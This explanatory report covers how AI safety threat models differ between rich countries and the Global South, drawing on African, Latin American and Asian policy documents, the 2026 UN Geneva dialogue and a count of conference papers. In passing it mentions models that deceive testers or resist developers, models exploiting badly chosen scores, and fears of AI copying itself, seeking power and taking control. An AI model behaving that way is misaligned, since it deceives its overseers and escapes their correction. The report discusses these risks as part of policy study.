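# Non-Western and Global South Threat Models and Research Capacity in AI Safety

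## What is a threat model, and why would it differ from place to place?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A few rich countries, especially the United States and the United Kingdom, conduct and fund most of this research, but people use AI systems almost everywhere. Some researchers, many of them African, Asian or Latin American, argue that the field has therefore neglected dangers that matter more outside those countries. Others answer that the worst dangers threaten everyone alike, and that it makes sense to study them where the laboratories are. Safety researchers can compare dangers across countries by using threat models, which break each danger down into the same parts.

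### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes how harm could occur. It covers the source of the harm, the path from that source to an injury or loss, the people exposed, the safeguards that might prevent it, and the chance of redress afterwards. For example, a fraudster might use a chatbot to write scam text messages. The fraudster and the chatbot are the source, and the path runs from the message to a reply to a money transfer. The people exposed are those who keep their savings on a phone. As safeguards, the chatbot may refuse to write such messages and a bank may delay unusual transfers. Redress depends on whether victims can get their money back and whether anyone who could stop the next fraud hears of this one.

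Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, trace threat modelling to the US and British militaries of the Second World War, whose planners tried to work out what a clever and determined enemy would do next. AI companies adopted the practice from computer security and national security and kept its focus on an enemy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong, defines threat modelling in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as a way of anticipating how hostile people might use a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat it as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends the harm.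 *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the term because some AI risks involve no enemy.

Ireri and colleagues use "threat model" more broadly, to cover misbehaving AI systems and failing infrastructure as well as attackers. The broader sense is better for comparing countries because many of the disputed harms, such as a mistranslated prescription, are unintended.

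### What changes with the place

Ireri and colleagues explain why one danger can do different damage in different places by separating the hazard (the source of danger) from the vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do harm) and the exposure (the surface where the two meet). Their example is malaria, which was the same hazard everywhere, although vulnerability and exposure differed. The World Health Organization's eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s used much the same methods around the world. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where weak health services still had to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication.

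The severity of a loss also depends on who bears it. Anthropic and OpenAI have set their thresholds for catastrophic harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues compare how a $200 billion disaster would affect the UK and Kenya. For the UK, the loss is about 6% of annual GDP, and the government could cover it from reserves, insurance and borrowing. For Kenya, it is about 150% of annual GDP, and the country's foreign reserves are $10 billion. Ireri and colleagues propose counting an economic loss as critical from 5% of a country's GDP, which is about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa. Their threshold for deaths is still an absolute number, in the thousands, so a small country could lose a large share of its population without reaching it.

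Some parts of a threat model hardly vary from place to place. Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what people intended, and Ireri and colleagues looked for a distinctly African version of it but found none. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, and a model that has learned to exploit a badly chosen score will do so in Lagos and London alike. However, they do expect unfamiliar languages and conditions in Africa to bring out faults the model already had.

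### Model risk and deployment risk

Model risk is risk from what an AI model can do or tends to do, wherever people use it. Standard examples are models that deceive their testers or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from how, where and by whom a system is used. For example, a welfare office might cut off payments on a system's recommendation and hear no appeals. Orembo (2026) uses this distinction in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* to argue that international safety work measures model risk but overlooks much of deployment risk.

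Most actual harms depend on both a model's capabilities and the circumstances in which it is used. Touzet and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, so a capability score is one input to a risk estimate, along with facts about attackers, targets and the path to harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides testing into three layers for similar reasons: what the system can produce, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), the EU's AI Act also makes a company's duties depend on the context in which its system runs, and the US standards agency NIST treats AI risk as partly social.

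*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and holds that a claim about a component's safety means nothing without a context of use. (AUC is a common accuracy score.) This claim seems too strong, because a lower error rate is worth having in nearly any setting. How much it is worth does vary between settings, and a small calculation can show by how much.

### An invented example: one chatbot in two districts

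This example and its numbers are invented. Two districts adopt the same medical chatbot. In each district, it answers 100,000 questions about medicines a year, and 1 answer in 100 contains a dangerous error. When nobody catches the error, 1 in 10 patients who receive the answer suffers a serious injury.

In the first district, a doctor reads the answers before patients act on them and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. The second district has no doctor, and patients and shopkeepers notice 10% of the errors on their own.

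The districts also differ in redress. All the errors come from one fault, which the company could repair if it knew about it. Patients in the first district complain to a health authority, and the company repairs the fault there after three months. The second district runs a separate copy of the chatbot, and its patients have nobody to complain to, so the fault there lasts all year.

| | District with doctors | District without doctors |
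|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers, if the fault lasts all year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous answers that nobody catches | 100 | 900 |
| Serious injuries, if the fault lasts all year | 10 | 90 |
| Months until repair | 3 | No repair that year |
| Expected serious injuries in the year | 2.5 | 90 |

Expected harm is the number of answers multiplied by the error rate, the share of errors that nobody catches, the chance of injury and the fraction of the year the fault lasts. These are the ordinary terms of a risk estimate, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) groups as how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run its course, and how much harm results. Expected harm is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 in the first district and 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 90 in the second. It is 36 times as high in the second district, but a tester who examined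 only the chatbot would report the same 1% error rate for both.

The effects of the remedies also differ between the two districts. Halving the chatbot's error rate would prevent about one injury in the first district and 45 in the second, so improving the model helps most where the safeguards are weakest. In the second district, a complaints line that led to a repair within three months would prevent even more injuries, 67 or 68, without any research on the model. With different numbers, the ranking of these remedies could change.

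The calculation includes only harm. If the second district had no medical advice before, the chatbot might prevent 200 injuries and cause 90, and the district would be right to keep it. In a related test, the Frontier Model Forum asks how much danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools.

How closely real places resemble the second district is an empirical question. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, according to figures cited by Ireri and colleagues, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal care. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. These facts don't establish what share of a chatbot's errors a clinic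 would catch, which is the most important number in the calculation.

### Two mistakes in testing

Ireri and colleagues warn against two mistakes in safety testing, the "framing trap" and the "portability trap". Both names come from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which is about software meant to treat people fairly.

Testers fall into the framing trap when they judge a model apart from its setting. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a program that scores defendants to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Its makers may guarantee that the scores, used as directed, keep racial disparity below some limit. But judges follow the scores inconsistently, and may depart from them more readily for one group than for another, so the guarantee does not extend to their decisions. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*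 (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a similar episode in banking. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines in 1993, he found that thieves had exploited faulty installation and careless procedures, and that almost none of the fraud came from broken mathematics.

The portability trap is the assumption that a result from one setting holds in another. Gaikwad's example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that reads blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people, and the calibration was sound for them. But a 2020 study found that the device missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, decades after hospitals began using it. Gaikwad calls the same problem in AI testing a "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the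 population that testers had in mind and the population that uses the system.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish a test's technical rigour from its fit to the place where people will rely on the result. A test can score high on one and low on the other, so making a standard test more rigorous does not by itself make it fit. There is some evidence that this problem arises even in medicine, where testing is comparatively strict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of medical models that did well on standard tests but still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers when researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions.

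AI safety researchers have not ignored context altogether. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) interprets their field as an attempt to escape the framing trap, because it brought people and society into the study of machines that engineers had treated as self-contained. But the paper argues that researchers sometimes stop widening the frame too early. Ireri and colleagues accept that no one can test every setting. They support including African settings with argument and the infrastructure figures, but they did not run the same evaluation in two settings and measure the difference.

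### What counts as AI safety research

Mainstream AI safety research usually means work on misalignment, loss of control and catastrophic misuse of advanced AI. It takes place at the leading AI companies, at the government bodies known as AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, and at the nonprofits around them. The Frontier Model Forum lists the dangers that companies have begun to agree on in their safety policies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives much the same list for the major developers. According to the Forum, companies agree on these dangers because countries generally recognise them, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks.

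Researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, include ethical, economic and environmental harms, and Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, counts biased algorithms among the field's traditional subjects. Ireri and colleagues, also writing about Africa, define the severe risks they want evaluators to test for much more narrowly. They count a risk as severe only if the harm is sudden and would not have happened without frontier AI. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would not qualify, nor would the 90 injuries in the invented district.

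If AI safety is defined broadly, a shortage of work on deployment risks is an imbalance within the field. If it is defined narrowly, those risks belong to public health, human rights law or consumer protection, and the question is whether researchers there are already dealing with them. Each test involves the same kind of choice, because somebody decides what counts as harm. Adan and colleagues point out that people can contribute tasks and translations to a test without having any say in that decision.

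### Names for regions

"Global South" refers loosely to Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. It is a political label, and the states it covers have little in common beyond a history outside the group of rich Western powers. "Global Majority" is a newer name for roughly the same places, chosen because most of the world's people live there. Okolo uses it for communities in Africa, the Caribbean, Latin America, the Middle East, Oceania, and Central, South and Southeast Asia.

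"Global South" and "non-Western" both group very different countries together. Okolo's February 2025 survey covers both the United Arab Emirates, which had invested $500 million in AI and backed its own family of models, and Turkmenistan and Kyrgyzstan, which had not published an AI strategy. India had just launched a safety institute. Smaller groupings have the same problem. Orembo stresses how much Africa's 54 countries differ in institutions and infrastructure, and Segun and colleagues add that Africa's history sets it apart from other marginalised regions. "Non-Western" is the broader label, since it includes China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The last three set up AI safety institutes around the same time as Britain and the United States.

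A claim about "the Global South" is safest when it names the feature it depends on, such as a shortage of doctors or a language with little digital text. These features also occur in rich countries.

### Three meanings of "underweighted"

The complaint that researchers underweight some risk can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

A risk can get less attention than its expected harm warrants. Comparing risks by expected harm does not automatically favour everyday harms. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, more than a great many faulty chatbots would cause, although nobody can check the 1 in 1,000 figure.

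It can also mean the risk gets less attention than the people exposed to it want. Patients in the second district might worry less about wrong doses than about the clinic passing their questions to the police. An outsider's estimate of expected harm would not settle whether their priorities were wrong.

Or it can mean that one more researcher would achieve more on this risk than on the risks that already have many. That depends on how many people already work on the risk and whether it lacks research or something else. The second district may need a nurse and a telephone line more than another paper. Decisions about where researchers and money should go require both the first and third meanings. In that combined sense, a risk is underweighted when it gets less research attention than both its expected harm and the value of further work would justify.

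Sociologists have studied the second meaning under the name "undone science", which is research that affected groups would find useful but that institutions leave unfunded or unfinished. The term draws attention to who sets the research agenda, and so to whether a gap in knowledge is accidental.

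## Which AI risks do governments and researchers outside the US and UK put first?

The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions after inviting them ahead of its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The figures combine rich and poor countries, so they can't show what the Global South wants. But they suggest that a government's priorities are a poor guide to what researchers and campaigners in the same country worry about.

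### The risks African researchers list

Segun and colleagues, 25 researchers and practitioners mostly at African institutions, group the continent's AI risks under the three headings of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Many of the examples they give under these headings come from outside international safety work.

The risks of malicious use include misuse by governments. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear that their governments will use facial recognition against the opposition. Altered audio clips and automated accounts spread falsehoods around Kenya's 2022 election, and fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money. Women in politics and journalism face fabricated abusive images. Segun and colleagues also count foreign influence as a risk, naming both American and Chinese companies. One of their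 examples is a 2020 report that China had spied on the African Union's headquarters through the building's cameras, an allegation the Chinese government denied.

Malfunctions include diagnostic tools that stop working during power cuts, and software trained mostly on American and European data. Meta's moderation system wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time in 2020. In Ethiopia, it failed to catch hate speech during the Tigray war. The systemic risks are mainly economic and environmental. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers, whose jobs may disappear if foreign firms automate customer service and data processing. Old computer hardware ends up in places like Agbogbloshie, a dump in Accra, and only 11 African countries have laws or policies on electronic waste.

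The evidence for these risks is uneven. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. This shows an attempt to influence the election, but not whether it changed any votes. Kenya's count of 840 million cyber threats in three months does not separate out those that involved AI. Segun and colleagues do not rank the risks, so a reader can't tell whether they would put mobile-money fraud above job losses. "Loss of control" appears in one of their headings, but the text under it is about military drones, mercenaries and armed groups that might hijack weapons. They hardly mention models that deceive or resist their developers.

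Segun and colleagues use the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries, to find out what African states are doing about AI safety. The index's researchers looked for work on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI in 41 African countries and found some in 11 (26.8%). A country counted if it had a single government policy, government action or outside initiative, so the figure does not mean that 11 governments test AI systems. Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds. The index's data end in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its continental AI strategy and before South Africa published a draft policy framework.

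### What African governments write and say

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied newer documents. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of the African Union and thirteen countries (their introduction says twelve). They rated each strategy for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific its plans for implementation were. They rated the speeches similarly and sorted governments into champions of development, advocates of governance, and those that balance the two.

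All fourteen strategies got the top rating for development. Nigeria links AI to its aim of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Ratings for safety varied much more. Nine countries and the African Union appear in both sets of documents:

| | Attention to safety in the strategy | Attention to safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
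| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

The strategies of Senegal, Egypt, Benin and Mauritania also rated low, as did Uganda's speeches. In four of the ten pairs, leaders paid less attention to safety in public than their officials did in the written strategies. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." These gaps fit Iluobe and Selvan's suspicion that governments promise more in their strategies than they can carry out.

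Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety, although they rate eight of the fourteen strategies medium or better. Their evidence is stronger on which risks governments discuss. Nearly everything governments wrote about safety concerned near-term harms such as disinformation, bias, surveillance and cybercrime, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate". They call longer-term dangers "structural": AI power concentrated in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. The distinction is not always clear. Iluobe and Selvan count dependence on foreign technology among the neglected structural risks, yet they also credit Kenya's strategy with discussing platform power and "data colonialism", the idea that foreign companies extract a country's data as colonial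 powers extracted its resources.

The ratings depend on the judgment of two readers, who do not report checking whether others would agree. They left out some documents because of their language. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the study describes the most engaged governments on the continent.

Governments may leave the longer-term risks aside because a country short of clinics, schools and electricity will treat AI safety as a luxury that can wait. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this explanation, but they point out that disinformation and surveillance are already present, and that large technology companies influence what governments see as a problem. Their reply is convincing for proximate harms but weaker for structural ones because, as they acknowledge, no African parliament could do much about a misaligned model or the concentration of AI power by passing a law at home.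 A ministry with a small staff may be right to spend its time on data protection. The case for doing more depends on whether several governments acting together would have any influence.

### Orembo's argument and the exchanges in Geneva

The Geneva meeting drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In his opening speech, included in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he asked for common ways to test frontier systems.

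Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, objected that countries had not yet agreed on what safety is. The safety session was about interoperability, or making national rules compatible, so it did not address this. Her deeper objection is that safety frameworks take for granted working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, jobs that leave records, and a press able to expose failures. A company's transparency report is useful when somebody will act on it, so it may change nothing in a country without those institutions.

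Orembo accepts that deception by frontier models and help with biological attacks are legitimate concerns. But she argues that credit scores that shut out informal workers, or a digital identity scheme that nobody can refuse, can be "existential" for the people affected, because the harm accumulates slowly. She also cites the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which reported that translation systems had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

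By her account, a delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards, and South Africa asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine transcript of the session, records Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired it, as saying that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. She argued that the countries with the computing power also influence which risks get measured and in which languages. She proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, tests in several languages and a common way to report incidents before the next Dialogue, in 2027. A representative of the United Arab Emirates added that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk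 AI", and that nothing guarantees that regulators in one country will learn of a safety failure in another.

These exchanges support part of Orembo's argument. She writes that most Global South governments argued over power and capacity. That is a demand for a say in the rules, but not necessarily for protection from the harms on her list, and a government that gained a say could use it to ask for data centres. Delegates had little reason to bring up the compulsory identity schemes and the welfare systems that allow no appeal, because governments themselves run them.

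The international agenda is also wider than Orembo suggests. Much of what Guterres said about safety concerned children whom chatbots had deceived or steered towards self-harm, and he insisted that humans must make the final decision in justice, health care and policing. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging, and loss of control is not among them. The four are AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

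In Geneva, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI primarily a development issue in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that poorer countries might come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. Research ICT Africa similarly says in *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) that foreign jurisdictions gain more from African data than Africans do.

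Two campaigning coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further. Their *Joint statement* (2026) describes a "neocolonial" industry that takes labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South and gives its people no control in return. They want publicly owned computing power and an end to corporate impunity. They also want AI governance to adopt the principle from climate negotiations that every country has duties, but those that did more to cause the problem carry more of the burden. None of their five demands is about catastrophic misuse or misalignment. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks states to agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that endanger human rights or democracy so badly that nobody should permit them.

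### The case for worrying about highly capable AI

Some people who write about the Global South want attention to stay on frontier models. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that concern about AI in general is not enough. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They list six dangers, most of which combine a new capability with a weakness that many poorer countries already have.

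Governments and researchers outside the US and UK start with the risk to jobs. Poorer countries have traditionally grown by selling cheap labour. If AI takes over remote office work, and robots later take over factory work, companies in rich countries would have less reason to send either abroad. Poorer countries' wages and export income would then fall together.

War could become deadlier because autonomous weapons let attackers risk fewer soldiers and less political backlash. Abungu and colleagues argue that armed groups in poor countries could acquire such weapons even if, as critics often say, they could not build them. They point out that foreign powers already send drones to the warring sides in Sudan, smugglers could supply others, and prices tend to fall.

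They argue that AI could strengthen authoritarian rule by making dictators less dependent on police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders or stage coups. A controllable AI system might do neither, and could monitor opponents continuously. Many of the countries concerned have recent experience of dictatorship, weak courts and poorly funded civil society groups.

They also expect manipulation to work better where people trust technology and have had less schooling, and they expect models trained on Western data and Western judgments to marginalize other cultures. The evidence for these claims is thinner. The claim about schooling is extrapolated from studies of misinformation, and the claim about culture relies partly on a study that found more secular values in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in GPT-3 and attributed the change to training on human ratings.

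The last danger is misalignment, which they think could cause mass death or even human extinction. They don't claim that the Global South is especially vulnerable to it, because an uncontrolled system would threaten everyone. But they argue that it would be especially unfair for people there to die from a technology that others built and mostly profit from. That gives the Global South a reason to care about alignment, though it doesn't follow that alignment research done there would look any different.

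Abungu and colleagues expect little from domestic law in these countries, since people can get around national blocks and the data centres may be abroad. They recommend expert groups on highly capable AI and coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) had already considered what Global South countries might contribute to the governance of catastrophic AI risk. The argument is weakest on how these countries would influence AI companies. The 2024 recommendations call for governments to use the leverage they have, but don't identify any that would make a leading AI company change its plans.

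### Latin America

Public debate about AI in Latin America centres on bias, job losses, surveillance, the extraction of the region's data, and sovereignty. Much of it reflects a fear that the region will always be a customer for models built elsewhere, in other people's languages and with other people's values. In Geneva, Costa Rica's minister said that international testing could not keep leaving out regional varieties of Spanish, Portuguese, and Indigenous and Creole languages.

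Lawmakers have mostly modeled their legislation on the EU's AI Act. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, and a law in Peru, sort AI uses by risk and protect fundamental rights. Brazil's bill, PL 2338, comes closest to the concerns of frontier safety work, with provisions on general-purpose models, systemic risk and serious incidents. Brazil's bill and Peru's law also prohibit autonomous weapons, but none of these texts has a provision on loss of control.

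Latin American researchers disagree about how much attention catastrophic AI risk deserves. Some regard talk of extinction as a Silicon Valley preoccupation that draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Others think Latin Americans should work on catastrophic risk directly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) comes closest to joining the two concerns. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without a sudden takeover by machines. Latin American writers on economic dependency have for decades described a similar loss of influence to foreign capital.

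### India and South-East Asia

India's government promotes AI adoption and also recognises a broad range of risks. Secure and trusted AI is one of seven themes in the declaration from the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The others include access to AI resources, training for workers, science and economic growth. The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 favour innovation over restraint and state that there is no immediate need for a separate AI law. They list loss of control as a risk, alongside malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. They also call for a risk classification based on evidence of harm in India.

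Indian civil society groups want that local evidence too, but they are less willing to assume that the existing approach to safety can be adapted. Tattle, a digital safety organisation that builds guardrails for AI, complains that current work concentrates on English-language models and their users and assumes that safety means the same thing everywhere. Tattle would begin by asking a community what it considers non-negotiable, which might be privacy, security or respect for cultural norms. It also asks whether anyone can make a model safe for a place its designers never had in mind. A coalition led by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative asked the UN for rules based on human rights and for money to help countries with few resources take part. The coalition, which calls itself MAP-AI, also covers frontier safety, with global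 leadership in AI safety and the safety of AI agents among its themes.

In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) call for trained regulators, judges, auditors and procurement officers before anything else. They say policymakers in their part of Asia are so busy keeping up with foreign technology that discussion of catastrophic risk has barely begun. They regret this, so the lack of discussion is poor evidence that the region's experts think the risk is small.

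### China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* does cover loss of control. A national standards committee published it in September 2024, and Chinese authorities revised it a year later. It is guidance and has no legal force of its own. The first version warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The revision made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Both versions also cover the risk of AI helping people with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. On these points the framework overlaps heavily with the safety policies of American AI companies.

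It differs from them on politics. The 2024 text lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content can threaten, and it warns of "cognitive warfare", in which AI spreads propaganda and disturbs another country's social order. China's binding rules are more explicit, as the 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Chinese developers therefore have to guard against models answering political questions too freely as well as escaping human control.

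Japan's representative in Geneva spoke mostly about making rules compatible. The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began with the other G7 countries, has a voluntary code under which AI developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Japanese officials, working especially with Singapore, have compared the process with the approach of ASEAN, the South-East Asian group. They found many more similarities than gaps, and attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, and separate safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It therefore covers both deployment risk and model risk, which debates about the Global South often present as competing priorities.

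### What the public worries about

Official documents can't show what ordinary people fear, and opinion surveys show it only in part. Abungu and colleagues cite three surveys from 2022 to 2024 that found people in developing countries were more trusting of AI or technology, or more optimistic about it, than people in rich countries. Abungu and colleagues consider that trust a weakness because it leaves people open to manipulation. It could also be a reasonable response to benefits people expect or have already had, and the surveys don't show which interpretation is right.

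One of the three surveys, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023), covered particular risks, with responses from more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Cybersecurity ranked at or near the top everywhere. Job losses were also a leading worry in India and South Africa, as was system failure in Japan. These answers are closer to the risks that Segun and colleagues describe than to the Chinese concern with ideology or the fear of uncontrolled AI. However, online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are better educated and better connected than most of the population, so people who have never had a bank account, for example, are unlikely to have been asked about automated credit scoring.

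### One threat model or several?

There does not seem to be a single non-Western threat model, but people in different places have similar concerns about safeguards. African researchers, Costa Rica's minister and the Indian groups all say that a country will struggle to protect people from systems it cannot test in its own languages and conditions. Latvia, whose language has about two million speakers, made a similar complaint in Geneva. Its delegate said that using AI in small languages costs several times as much as in large ones and that the gap in quality is growing. Latvia is in the European Union and NATO, but like the other countries, it is a buyer of AI. China is not in the same position, because it builds its own frontier models.

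Chinese regulators treat the state as a safeguard against dangerous content, while Segun and colleagues often treat it as the source of danger, as when Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 so that it could delete posts it disliked. A filter that blocks calls to protest therefore counts as a safeguard in the Chinese threat model but as a harm in theirs. Segun and colleagues also list Chinese companies among foreign influences, so the label "non-Western" covers both these sellers and some of the customers most worried about them.

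The remedies conflict as well, even within a single region. Governments want data centres to reduce their dependence, while campaigners object to the water, land and energy they use. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Open-weight models give a country more control because it can run them itself, but Segun and colleagues warn that terrorist groups already use freely available AI tools for propaganda. Abungu and colleagues fear that a government that gains control of its own AI may also use it against its opponents.

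There are therefore several threat models, and some contradict each other. Orembo's disagreement with Abungu and colleagues is milder. Both want courts, regulators and civil society groups strong enough to challenge a powerful system, whether that is a faulty credit-scoring tool today or an autocrat's surveillance agent in ten years. They differ over what to study next. Orembo's argument implies that a new researcher in Nairobi should test systems already in use there, rather than study what the leading companies are about to build, as Abungu and colleagues' argument would suggest.

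## What does published AI safety research study, and what does it leave out?

Whether the researcher in Nairobi would fill a gap depends on what other safety researchers already study. Conference papers are the easiest record to count, because machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at a few large annual conferences. Silva and Oduro (2026) made one large count in *Whose Safety?*. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, so they first had to measure what the field studies.

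### Sorting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro collected the main-programme papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. About three quarters came from four general machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and a fifth from three conferences on language processing. Three conferences on ethics and society supplied the remaining 2.5%.

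A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek classified each paper into one of four categories based on its title and abstract. "Safety" covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. "Ethics" covered harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. The other two categories were general machine learning and the reliability of narrower systems.

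This first pass picked out 8,374 possible safety or ethics papers. In a second pass, a version of the same model rated how central safety or ethics was to each paper, and Silva and Oduro dropped those in which it was minor. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. Because the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, there is little support here for the complaint that safety research has displaced work on present harms. But ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, and its share at the machine-learning and language conferences fell to 4.2%.

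### Many models, few people

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422); and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended (398). Only 28 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, the control of untrustworthy models, or biological risk, far fewer than public debate would lead people to expect. One reason is that AI companies and nonprofits often publish this work as reports and preprints, which Silva and Oduro left out. Another is that papers on other topics can also help prevent a catastrophe. For example, a better way to read a model's internal workings might expose deception.

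Safety and ethics researchers also rely on different evidence:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

An automated metric is a score that a computer calculates, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. A paper can use several kinds of evidence, so the 94% figure does not mean that safety researchers use only automated metrics. The figure for deployed systems is more revealing, because 0.8% is only about 17 papers in six years. Ethics researchers also seldom study deployed systems, although they do so about six times as often as safety researchers. In the invented example of the two districts, research based on automated metrics would measure the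 chatbot's 1% error rate but not how many of the errors somebody catches.

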